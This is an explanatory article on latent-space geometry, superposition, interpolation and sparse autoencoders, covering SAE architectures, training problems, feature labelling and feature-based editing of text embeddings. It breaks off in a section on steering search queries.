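# Sparse autoencoder features, linear representations and interpolation in latent spaces

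## What do embedding, direction and interpolation mean here?

A latent space is the vector space in which a neural network represents what it processes. Each sentence, word or image becomes a list of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in that space. Inputs with similar meanings tend to lie close together, some properties of an input seem to correspond to fixed directions, and a point halfway between two inputs often decodes to something sensible. The linear representation hypothesis, which comes in several versions, is the claim that networks store concepts as directions that add together. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few learned directions, rest on the same assumption. The hypothesis may also explain why halfway points decode sensibly, but that would need to be shown.

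### From a sentence to a vector

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. It has one learned vector for each token in its vocabulary. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) explains that these starting vectors don't depend on context, so "bank" begins with the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. The layers of the network then update every vector in the sequence with information from the others. Each vector has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 (2019) and 12,288 in GPT-3 (2020).

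An activation is the vector that the network holds at one layer and one position while processing text. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "The keys on the table ...", with the computation paused at the last word. The next word should be "are", not "is", so the vector at "table" has to carry the information that the subject is plural, although "table" is singular. A sentence has one activation for every layer at every position, which easily comes to several hundred.

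An embedding is a single vector for the whole input. Models built for search or comparison produce one by condensing their activations, commonly by averaging the last layer's vectors over all positions. Many image models do something similar, using small square patches of the picture instead of tokens. (The literature also calls a token's starting vector an "input embedding", which is a different object.) The difference between embeddings and activations matters for interpolation because a separate model turns an altered embedding back into text or an image, whereas an altered activation goes back into the middle of the network it came from, where the remaining layers process it.

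To compare two vectors, multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up the products. This sum is the dot product. It grows with the lengths of the vectors as well as with their agreement, so researchers usually divide it by both lengths, which leaves the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the vectors point in almost the same direction. If b is (−4, 3) instead, the cosine is 0 and the vectors are orthogonal (at right angles). Opposite vectors have a cosine of −1.

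A cosine means little without a baseline. Luisto computed the cosine for every pair of token vectors in 13 small, older models. The average was 0.02 in the base version of RoBERTa, 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.44 in one version of BERT. A cosine of 0.3 would stand out in RoBERTa but be unremarkable in the other two.

### A concept as a direction

We can embed the sentence "The bread is fresh" and its French translation, subtract the first vector from the second, and repeat this for a few hundred other pairs. If the differences all point roughly the same way, the shared direction is a candidate for the concept "written in French". Adding it to the embedding of a new English sentence should then give a vector near the embedding of the French version, and the dot product of any embedding with it should be higher for French text than for English. Taking the dot product is the simplest form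 of probing (reading a concept from a vector), and adding the direction is the simplest form of steering (editing a vector to change a model's output). The method may not work for every model. If a multilingual model was trained to give translations the same embedding, for example, the differences would be very small.

The best-known example concerns single words. Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", comes out close to "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, took this and similar findings as grounds for a general picture, in which a vector h is a sum of directions, each scaled by the strength of its concept. In the notation of Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*:

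h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here w₁ might be the direction for "written in French" and f₁ the degree to which the input is French. Only this final sum is linear. Whether a text is French is a complicated function of its letters, and the network may need many nonlinear layers to compute it. The hypothesis is about how the network stores the result.

### More concepts than dimensions

One objection to this picture is that a space of 1,024 dimensions has at most 1,024 directions at right angles to one another, while a large language model seems to distinguish millions of concepts. Right angles are useful because a dot product with one direction is then unaffected by components along the others. The proposed answer is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal.

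Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. In 1,024 dimensions, their cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√1024, or about 0.03, so most pairs are within two degrees of a right angle. If we rotate the axes so that the first direction lies along one of them, the cosine is the second vector's coordinate on that axis. The second vector has length 1, so its 1,024 squared coordinates add up to 1 and each averages 1/1024. The standard deviation is the square root of that average. The same calculation in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives 0.051, or about 2.9 degrees, for 384 dimensions. In three dimensions the standard deviation is 0.58, so intuition from ordinary space doesn't help here.

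That describes a typical pair, but 8,000 directions form about 32 million pairs, and some will be much further from perpendicular. Luisto used random sampling, random projection and numerical optimisation to search for sets in which every pair is close to perpendicular. The best set of 8,000 directions in 1,024 dimensions, nearly eight directions per dimension, had no cosine above 0.071 in absolute value, so every pair was within about four degrees of a right angle.

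In theory, far more directions are possible, since the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension, but the theoretical guarantee is weaker than it sounds at realistic sizes. Papers usually cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for this growth, and Luisto's direct application of it to 768 dimensions guarantees only 13 directions, even with cosines of up to a third allowed. The simulations are better evidence for models of this size.

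When feature directions are only nearly orthogonal, they interfere, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. Levine illustrates this with five directions in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, the dot product with the first direction is 1.31, and the extra 0.31 comes from the neighbour. In 1,024 dimensions, a second feature typically shifts the reading by only 0.03, but the shifts accumulate. If 100 other features are present at strength 1 and their overlaps have random signs, the error is around √100 × 0.03, or 0.3, about as large as in the pentagon. Superposition therefore works only if each input involves few of the features.

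Some combinations of features cannot be recovered. Shi and colleagues consider three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A simple nonlinear readout recovers a feature exactly when it is the only one present. But when all three are present at equal strength, their directions cancel to the zero vector, and no method can distinguish that input from one with no features.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and varied how often each feature was present. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. The researchers thought it very unclear what carries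 over from these small networks and synthetic data to real models. The result makes superposition plausible in large language models but doesn't establish that it occurs there.

### The line between two points

Linear interpolation moves from a vector a to a vector b along the straight line between them:

x(t) = (1 − t)a + tb, with t running from 0 to 1

At t = 0 the point is a, at t = 1 it is b, and at t = 0.5 each coordinate is the average of the two. The formula applies to any pair of vectors, so computing a midpoint doesn't show that it means anything. The midpoint can also differ in length from the original vectors. For two perpendicular vectors of length 1, it has length 0.71. This is one reason some practitioners prefer spherical interpolation, which follows the arc between the vectors and keeps the length fixed.

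To see what an intermediate point represents, researchers pass it to a generator, a model trained to turn latent vectors back into text or images. The generator runs the same calculation as it does for the vector of a real input, so it returns an output even for a vector that no real input would produce. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure for text, which is to encode two sentences, interpolate between their vectors, and decode the intermediate points into sentences. *Transition Information Density* (2026) warns that interpolation in a learned space does not guarantee meaningful intermediate points, and that they could be arbitrary noise.

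### Three tests of coherence

People call such outputs "coherent" in several senses. The least demanding sense is that the output is well formed, as with a grammatical sentence or an image without smears or stray limbs. A fluent text generator has learned to write grammatical sentences and may do so for nearly any vector it receives, so a grammatical sentence decoded from a midpoint is, on its own, weak evidence about the latent space.

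A stricter test is whether a sentence's meaning lies between those of the endpoints. If the endpoints are "The dog slept on the porch" and "The cat slept in the garden", then "The cat slept on the porch" passes, but "Share prices fell on Tuesday" fails even though it is well formed. The test requires some scale of meaning, which not every pair of endpoints has. For example, it is hard to name anything between "It is raining" and "It is not raining".

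The remaining test is whether the output changes gradually along the path. A generator that returns the dog sentence for every t below 0.5 and the cat sentence for every t above it would fail, because its output changes in a single jump, even though every output is well formed and none strays outside the endpoints. The test is harder to apply to text because words are discrete and some jumps are unavoidable, so the most one can ask for is several small jumps instead of one large one. Equations are easier to check. *Learning the Geometry of Admissible Hypotheses through Inductive Bias in Training Distributions* (2026) reports an interpolation between a wave equation and an equation of first order in time, with the output decoded at equally spaced points. Both the coefficients and the set of terms changed smoothly along the path.

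A path can also change gradually but fail on form. Blending two portraits pixel by pixel gives a smooth transition from one to the other, but the midpoint is a double exposure, not a face. Passing one test therefore doesn't guarantee passing the others, so a report of "smooth interpolation" is hard to judge unless it is clear which test the outputs passed.

### Two claims that need separating

Discussions of latent spaces often conflate the claim that concepts are directions with the claim that straight paths between inputs stay meaningful. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, for instance, discusses sentence interpolation and the linear representation hypothesis together, as parts of one geometry. The claim about directions concerns how the vectors of real inputs lie relative to one another, while the claim about paths concerns points that may not belong to any real input and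 what a generator produces from them.

Suppose "written in French" were a perfect direction. Halfway between the embeddings of an English sentence and its French translation, the strength of "French" would be one half. Few ordinary sentences are half French, and the direction doesn't determine whether the generator will write English, French, a mixture or gibberish. A coherent path also doesn't show that concepts are directions, because such a path could exist in a space where no concept has a fixed direction.

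To tell how much of the coherence found in experiments comes from concepts being directions, we have to rule out two other explanations. Training may have taught the generator to turn almost any vector in the region into sensible output. Or the path may be short enough to be nearly straight even if the space is curved.

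## How does a sparse autoencoder turn a vector into readable features?

If a vector is a sum of a few directions drawn from a set much larger than the number of dimensions, reading it means finding those directions and their strengths. Individual coordinates don't help much. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron (one coordinate of an activation) in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns directions from a large sample of vectors. It searches for a set of directions, called a dictionary, such that each vector needs only a few of them.

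### From sparse coding to language models

The problem is older than language models. In 1993, Mallat and Zhang showed how to write a signal as a sum of a few elements from an overcomplete dictionary, one with more elements than the signal has dimensions. In 1996, Olshausen and Field learned the dictionary itself from natural images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results matched the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex surprisingly well.

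Classic methods of this kind search separately for the feature strengths in each vector, which is too slow for the billions of activations a language model produces. An SAE replaces the search with an encoder, which is one matrix multiplication followed by a simple nonlinear step. Bricken and colleagues also preferred the SAE because a thorough search might recover features that the language model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE has roughly the computing power of one of the model's own layers.

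The standard formulation of SAEs in later work comes from two papers that appeared in autumn 2023. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, addressed the same problem of neurons with several unrelated meanings, and suspected that superposition was the cause. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

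### One pass through the autoencoder

Suppose that x is a vector of 1,024 numbers and the dictionary has m = 8,000 features with directions d₁, d₂ and so on. The SAE computes a list of strengths z, and from it a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

The SAE first subtracts a learned vector b from the input, which can remove whatever all the inputs have in common. This shared part can be large. In the smallest GPT-2, for example, the token vectors have a large component in the same direction. Without b, the SAE would have to use some of its features to represent that component.

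The encoder matrix W has one row of 1,024 numbers for each feature. The dot product of a row with x − b is a first estimate of how strongly that feature is present. The vector c adds one learned number per feature, which raises or lowers the level at which the feature switches on. ReLU, the nonlinear step, sets every negative result to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a well-trained SAE, nearly all of the 8,000 strengths in z are zero.

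The SAE decoder rebuilds the vector by multiplying each direction by its strength, summing the results and adding b back. The vector x doesn't have to come from the middle of a language model. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) applies nearly the same equations to image embeddings, with one vector for each picture.

### A worked example in the plane

We can reuse the three directions 120 degrees apart from Shi and colleagues' example. Each has length 1, and the cosine between any two is −0.5. We set both biases to zero and make each encoder row equal to the matching dictionary direction.

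For the input 2d₁, the three dot products are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which leaves the code (2, 0, 0), and the SAE decoder returns 2d₁ exactly. For the input d₁ + d₂, the dot product with d₁ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the one with d₂ is also 0.5, and the one with d₃ is −1. The code is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right two features at half their true strengths, so the reconstruction points in the right direction but is half as long as the input.

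Different encoder weights wouldn't solve this. To measure d₁'s strength correctly when either neighbour is also present, an encoder row would need a dot product of 1 with d₁ and 0 with both d₂ and d₃. But the three directions add up to zero, so a row's dot products with them must also add up to zero. The error arises because the encoder computes the code in one step. A search over possible codes would find the right answer, since (1, 1, 0) is the sparsest set of non-negative strengths that rebuilds the input.

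In 1,024 dimensions, feature directions interfere much less. At the typical cosine of 0.03, the input d₁ + d₂ gives each feature a strength of 1.03, so the reconstruction is only 3% too large. With a cosine of −0.03, it would be 3% too small.

The other 7,998 features cause a different problem. Their dot products with the input are small, typically around 0.04 in size, but about half are positive, so ReLU lets through about 4,000 spurious features. A random direction scaled by its dot product with the input gives, on average, 1/1,024 of the input. Together, 4,000 such contributions add up to 3.9 times the input, making the whole reconstruction nearly five times too large. The encoder therefore needs to discard small dot products, and SAE designs differ mostly in how they do this.

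### The loss, and why it includes a penalty

Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions together so as to make the following quantity small on average over the sample:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The second, known as the L1 penalty, is the sum of the strengths times a constant λ that the researcher chooses. Training uses no names of concepts. Researchers hope that sparse features will also be readable because they assume that each concept a network stores is present in only a few inputs.

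With an overcomplete dictionary, many different codes can rebuild the same vector exactly, so accuracy alone can't determine which code to use. In the plane example, (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1) and (4, 2, 2) all rebuild 2d₁, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel. Their L1 sums are 2, 5 and 8, so the penalty favours the first.

Researchers want to keep L0, the number of active features, small. But a count doesn't change when a weight moves slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training, and researchers penalize the L1 sum instead. An SAE could halve this penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active features by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. Fixing the length of each direction at 1 prevents this.

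Even with that fix, the penalty makes the strengths too small. Suppose only d₁ is present, with a true strength of 2. The loss is then (2 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 2 − λ/2. If λ is 0.4, the best strength is 1.8. The penalty subtracts the same 0.2 from strong and weak features, so a feature with a true strength of 0.3 falls to 0.1, and one below 0.2 disappears.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, tested whether this shrinkage happens in practice. They kept the dictionary and the choice of active features in trained SAEs fixed, and recomputed only the strengths to minimise the reconstruction error. The strengths rose on average in SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, as expected if training had shrunk them, but not in SAEs trained without it. Correcting the strengths closed only part of the accuracy gap between the two designs,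 so the L1 version had other faults besides shrinkage.

### Repairs to the basic design

Gao and colleagues adapted TopK, the design without the penalty, from Makhzani and Frey (2013). It computes all the encoder's readings, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Because k directly fixes the number of active features, the loss needs only the squared error, and researchers don't have to try different values of λ to reach a desired L0. In the example with 8,000 directions, TopK with k = 2 would return the two true features at 1.03 and discard the spurious ones.

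However, every input gets the same k, whether it is simple or complicated. If only d₁ were present, TopK with k = 2 would also keep whichever other direction overlapped most with d₁. Gao and colleagues noted this themselves and thought it would be better to constrain the average number of active features.

JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced for SAEs, lets the number vary by giving every feature its own threshold. If aᵢ is the encoder's reading for feature i and θᵢ is the threshold, then

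zᵢ = aᵢ if aᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

An ordinary ReLU with a negative encoder bias can also discard weak readings, but the bias lowers the strong ones too. In the 8,000-direction example, a bias of −0.2 would remove nearly all the spurious features but reduce the strengths of the two true features from 1.03 to 0.83. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.2 would remove the same spurious features and leave the true strengths at 1.03.

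The thresholds are hard to train. Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise L0 itself, and for any single vector a tiny change in θᵢ usually leaves the loss unchanged, so there is again no slope to follow. The average loss over many vectors does change smoothly, because some of them have readings close to the threshold. Training therefore uses the readings in a narrow window around θᵢ to estimate whether raising it would reduce the penalty by more than it would increase the reconstruction error. On activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, the resulting SAEs were at least as accurate as TopK at equal sparsity. Unlike with TopK, however, researchers must again adjust λ by trial to reach a chosen L0.

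Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed the average number of active features per vector but let the number vary between vectors. For a batch of 4,096 vectors and k = 32, their method ranks all the readings in the batch and keeps the largest 131,072, an average of 32 per vector. In their test, the number of active features ran from 1 to more than 80, with a cluster of very low counts at the marker that opens a text, where the activation carries little information. Under this ranking, whether a feature stays active for one vector depends on the other vectors in the batch. To avoid this, the trained SAE uses one fixed threshold for all features, estimated from the smallest readings kept in training.

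BatchTopK reconstructed GPT-2 activations more accurately than TopK or JumpReLU. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, its reconstructions were again closer to the originals, but when substituted into the language model, they preserved its predictions better than JumpReLU's only at the sparsest setting, k = 16. A smaller squared error evidently doesn't guarantee that a reconstruction keeps the information the model uses.

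The Matryoshka SAE changes the loss and can keep BatchTopK's selection rule. It addresses a side effect of sparsity in large dictionaries. If "comma" has its own feature, activating "comma" and "punctuation mark" together uses two features where one would do, so training tends to drop or distort the general one. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, require several nested parts of the dictionary to rebuild the vector on their own. With 10,000 features, for instance, the first 100, the first 1,000 and the full set might each produce a reconstruction, and the loss adds up their errors:

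L = ‖x − x̂₁₀₀‖² + ‖x − x̂₁₀₀₀‖² + ‖x − x̂₁₀₀₀₀‖²

The first 100 features have to work for every input, so they come to represent general concepts, while later features represent specific ones. The extra requirements make the full reconstruction slightly less accurate. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the design does well on benchmarks but describes the problem as only partly solved.

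Several of these designs remain in use. Barez and colleagues report that the L1 version now serves mainly as a baseline, that the public SAE collections for Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models use JumpReLU, and that the collection for Llama 3.1 8B uses TopK. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK. TopK is a practical choice when there is little time for tuning.

### Features that never switch on

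Many features in a badly trained SAE are dead, meaning they never or almost never activate. They are hard to revive through training. When a feature's strength is zero for a vector, slightly changing its encoder row leaves the strength at zero, and changing its direction doesn't affect the reconstruction. If the strength is zero for every vector in the sample, the feature gets no training signal.

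A feature can die because its starting weights point to a region with few vectors, because a heavy penalty switches it off early, or because other features already represent the common patterns. Gao and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it did not activate once in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their features died. They also cite another group's SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive.

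Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead features by resampling. At intervals during training, they reset the encoder weights of features that had long been inactive to match vectors that the SAE was rebuilding badly. Gao and colleagues instead started each encoder row in the same direction as its dictionary entry, so that each feature first responds to vectors it can help rebuild. They also added an auxiliary loss, which trains the most promising dead features to rebuild the part of the vector that the active features have failed to rebuild. (The usual settings, according to Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, are 512 dead features and a loss weight of 1/32.) With both measures, only 7% of the features were dead in an SAE with 16 million features.

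Smaller SAEs may have few dead features. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which used embeddings of scientific abstracts, found dead features only at k = 16, and all of them were active again by the end of training.

### Sparsity against accuracy

Researchers usually describe an SAE with two numbers. One is L0, averaged over many inputs. The other is variance explained, which compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average vector x̄:

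variance explained = 1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²)

A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that always returns the average scores 0. Some papers report the fraction itself, calling it normalised error or fraction of variance unexplained.

Because this measure squares the errors, it can be high even when the feature strengths are far off. In the plane example, the input d₁ + d₂ has length 1 and its reconstruction has length 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25. If the average vector is zero and all inputs are like this one, the SAE explains 75% of the variance even though every strength is half what it should be.

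With a dictionary of fixed size, allowing more active features makes the reconstruction more accurate. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for this tradeoff to their SAEs for GPT-4. For 16 million features, it predicts that about 30% of the variance is left unexplained with 32 active features and 23% with 128. Larger dictionaries also reduce the error, but part of the error in the formula doesn't depend on dictionary size. With 32 active features, that part is about 20% of the variance. The researchers suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise or other kinds of structure that the SAE can't capture as a sparse sum. The formula can't hold for dictionaries of unlimited size, though, since a large enough dictionary could have one entry for every possible vector.

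A better score does not always mean a better SAE. In that extreme case, with a separate entry for every vector, L0 would be 1 and the reconstruction perfect, but the dictionary would only list the data and reveal no shared concepts. When L0 approaches the number of dimensions, almost any dictionary can rebuild the vector. Between these extremes, the best L0 depends on the purpose. Gao and colleagues found that more active features made it easier to find a single feature matching a known concept, such as the language of a text, but made features harder to explain by simple patterns of words.

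A more direct test for activations is to put the reconstruction back into the language model and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. The score depends on the scale used. Many papers define zero as the model's performance when the activation is replaced with zeros, and on that scale the SAE with 16 million features recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. But replacing the activation with zeros does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues also compared training compute, and found that GPT-4 with the reconstruction predicted as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Neither test applies directly to an SAE trained on embeddings from a search model, which doesn't predict next tokens.

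### Naming the features

After training, a feature is a direction identified only by a number, such as 4,217, and researchers still have to work out what it responds to. There are tens of thousands of features, so they use a language model to do this. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version, in which the language model receives 10 random phrases that activate the feature and 10 that don't, then writes a label for what the first 10 share, such as "mentions of dogs".

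A language model will produce a label for any set of phrases, so the label needs to be tested. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) sort documents into bands by how strongly the feature responds to them, with a separate band for those on which it is inactive. They show a language model excerpts from 10 documents across these bands, with the responsible words highlighted, and ask for a description of at most 20 words. The model then uses the description to predict the band of each of 50 documents. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true bands, which is 1 if the order is perfect and around 0 if the description doesn't help. To build a detector of AI-written text that people could inspect, they used only features that scored above a threshold, which was 0.7 in their main comparison.

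Sampling from all the bands matters because a feature can have a clear meaning when it activates most strongly and an unclear one when it activates more weakly. Gao and colleagues found that many features, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning across random activations, as opposed to the strongest ones. A small sample can also miss a less common meaning. If one in 20 of a feature's activations is unrelated to the rest, 10 random examples will include none of the unrelated ones about 60% of the time.

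Labels also tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" covers every case in which the feature activates, but also countless cases in which it doesn't. One automated scoring method still rated such a label highly. Testing the label on random phrases that don't activate the feature is unlikely to reveal the mistake, because few of them contain "stop". The test would have to include phrases that contain "stop" but don't activate the feature, and finding such near misses for every feature takes a lot of work. The problem gets worse in larger SAEs, whose features are more specific.

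Some features can't be labeled by topic because they have no fixed topic. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied features of Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Some of these track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, which is hard to see in short excerpts. Others seem to mark the current subject, whatever it is. In one text, two features with opposite directions separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer. In another, they separated healthcare from a press conference.

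To test this interpretation, the researchers steered the model along such features and had a language model judge which feature's examples the continuation resembled. When the examples came from the same text, the judge rated at most about 5% of cases unclear for the pairs with the clearest effects, compared with 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. The researchers could not rule out that the features have a general meaning that is hard to describe, but a labeller shown phrases from 10 unrelated texts would be unlikely to find either that meaning or one specific to a single text.

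Another pair of features in the same model tracks how uncertain the model's next-token prediction is, and the tokens on which these features are active show no obvious pattern. In such cases, it helps to look at how a feature affects the model's output. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes the dot product of a feature's direction with the output vector of every token. The tokens with the highest values are those the feature makes more likely. Sun and colleagues used this method to identify features that promote tokens starting with a particular letter. The method doesn't reveal what the uncertainty features do, since the tokens they promote are mostly ones that hardly appeared in training. Sun and colleagues found their role only by removing their directions from the activations and measuring how the spread of the model's predictions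 changed.

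## What do sparse autoencoders find in text and image embeddings?

Most of the SAEs described so far were trained on activations, which are far more plentiful than embeddings. A 200-word abstract yields roughly 250 activations from one layer but only one embedding. Bricken and colleagues had 8 billion activations from a small language model, whereas the largest set of text embeddings in this section has 31 million.

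A feature of an activation can respond to one word in one grammatical position, and many such features help the model predict the next token. A feature of an embedding responds to the whole text, so it is more likely to represent a topic, a tone or a form, and it doesn't show which word triggered it.

Averaging activations over tokens may weaken the signal from small details. Suppose a model averages over 100 tokens, and a feature for the number "two" has strength 4 at one token and 0 at the others. Its average strength is 0.04, which an SAE would probably discard.

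*Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* reports higher interpretability scores for document-level features than for features from SAEs trained on language model activations. This is plausible, since a labelling model can identify the topic of an abstract more easily than the role of a single token.

### Prism: features of 31 million sentences

Linus Lee did most of the work on Prism between December 2023 and February 2024, while he was a researcher at the software company Notion. He wanted an interface for editing text by its meaning. He split Minipile, a collection of English text, into about 31 million sentences and embedded each one with Contra, a text autoencoder he had built earlier. Contra can turn an embedding back into text, so he could edit a vector and read the result.

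Lee used the ReLU design with an L1 penalty. The embedding width ranged from 512 to 2,048 depending on the model, and he tried dictionaries 8, 16, 32 and 64 times as large. He got good results only at 8 times, which is about 8,000 features for embeddings of 1,024 numbers. He had GPT-4 label each feature from the 50 sentences that activated it most, then estimate what share of the strongly activating sentences and what share of the non-activating ones fitted the label. The label's confidence score is the first share minus the second, so a vague label such as "factual English sentences", which fits both groups, scores close to zero.

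Many features represented topics, such as railways, baking or cell biology. Others responded to wording or form, such as sentences that begin with "Despite", the dash that opens a bulleted item, or the modal verbs "can" and "could". There were also features for the number "two", French and JavaScript code. Larger embedding models had more specific features. The smallest model had a general feature for Christian themes, while the largest had separate features for apocalyptic themes, Bible verses with verse numbers, and Bible verses without them. Lee chose these examples by hand, not through a systematic survey, so they show the range of features but not what a typical one is like.

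### Three ways to edit an embedding

The simplest edit is vector addition, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the embedding:

x′ = x + s·dᵢ

Lee's second method makes the change inside the SAE. It encodes the embedding, sets the feature's strength zᵢ to a chosen value t, decodes, and adds back the part of the embedding that the SAE had failed to rebuild. He expected cleaner edits from this, because the SAE has learned to undo some of the interference between features. But everything except the edited feature cancels:

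x′ = x + (t − zᵢ)·dᵢ

This is also vector addition, with a different step size. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Ye and colleagues, 2024) points out the same equivalence for its own edits. If Lee's two methods gave different sentences, the cause was presumably the step size or some implementation detail.

Lee's third method, "feature gradients", does change the direction of the edit. Editing one feature can also change the reading for another if their directions overlap. Lee's example is a pair of features for economics and the US government, whose directions may overlap because the features often occur together. Suppose their cosine is 0.3, the encoder rows equal the directions, and an embedding contains only economics, at strength 1. Adding the government direction at strength 1 brings both readings to 1.3, although the edit was meant to leave economics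 at 1. To get a reading of 1 for both, the embedding has to be about 0.77 times the sum of the two directions, since 0.77 + 0.3 × 0.77 ≈ 1.

With thousands of features, there is usually no embedding that gives exactly the desired SAE readings. Feature gradients therefore starts from the result of plain addition and adjusts the embedding in small steps, 500 by default, to reduce the squared difference between the actual and desired readings.

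Lee compared the methods on a description of his own research. It concerns "the future of knowledge representation and creative work", and hopes to make people "clearer thinkers and more prolific dreamers". He then turned up a feature for nautical terms:

- Vector addition gave "Her research investigates the development of shipboard knowledge and understanding aided by creative work", followed by a sentence about sailors and engineers making vessels.
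- Changing the feature inside the SAE gave research into "the representation of human knowledge and navigating under sail", which helps crews become "more brilliant navigators".
- Feature gradients gave research into "maritime exploration and art and human knowledge aided by ship building", and a crew who become "better thinkers and more prolific swimmers".

The last version stays closest to the original phrasing but still replaces "I" with "she" and software interfaces with crew training. Lee didn't measure which method works better, but his impression after hundreds of edits was that addition works best for broad features such as topic and style, and feature gradients for specific ones such as a word or a number.

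Lee called the project a proof of concept. He trained on about 30 million vectors, with two passes over the data, while published SAEs for language models had used tens of billions. He labelled features only from their strongest activations, which can hide a second meaning, and his scoring was less rigorous than the methods he imitated. He had not tried embedding models other than Contra, though he expected the technique to transfer. Prompting a larger model was still a better way to edit text. Some of his edits were also rough. For example, the "written in French" feature produced broken French, though he was surprised that it worked at all, because the model's training data was mostly filtered for English.

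### Feature families in scientific abstracts

O'Neill and colleagues embedded 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine learning abstracts with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, then trained separate TopK SAEs for the two fields. The three SAEs they studied most had 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 features, with 16, 32 and 64 active per abstract, respectively.

GPT-4o wrote each feature's label from the five abstracts that activated the feature most and some that did not activate it. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, then used the label to rate its confidence that each of six new abstracts activated the feature, as three of them did. The median correlation between its confidence and whether the abstracts activated the feature was between 0.85 and 0.98 in astronomy, but only 0.65 to 0.71 in machine learning. SAEs with fewer features scored higher, probably because their features were coarser. The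 scores are likely to be too high, because six abstracts are few for a correlation and three inactive ones drawn at random will seldom include one on a similar topic to the feature.

O'Neill and colleagues also grouped related features within one SAE into "feature families", each with a general parent feature and several more specific children. To find them, they counted how often each pair of features was active on the same abstract and divided by how often one of the two was active. They kept the strongest links that formed a tree and pointed each link from the more common feature to the rarer one. A family is every feature that can be reached from one starting feature by following the links. They then removed the parents and repeated the procedure to find smaller families.

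The typical family had five to seven members, and between 23% and 41% of features belonged to a family whose label predicted well. In a real hierarchy, children should be active with their parent but seldom with each other. In astronomy, overlap with the parent was 7 to 12 times as large as overlap among the children. In machine learning it was only 1.2 to 3.5 times as large, which is much weaker evidence. Even the high ratios may partly reflect chance, because the procedure always makes the more common feature the parent, and a common feature would overlap more with everything else by chance.

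A related effect is feature splitting, in which an SAE with a larger dictionary has several specific features where one with a smaller dictionary has a single general feature. Some researchers consider splitting a defect because it means the list of features depends on the size of the dictionary. *From Atoms to Trees* (2026) instead takes it as direct evidence that the model represents concepts in a hierarchy, and uses it to arrange features in trees.

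### Steering a search

O'Neill and colleagues also edited search queries. For each of 50 real queries per field, they set one of the query's active features to zero and increased an unrelated feature. They then retrieved the ten papers whose embeddings had the highest cosine similarity with the edited query. A language model compared the results before and after the edit and picked, from five options, which feature had gone up or down. As a baseline, another language model reworded the query to try to make the same changes.

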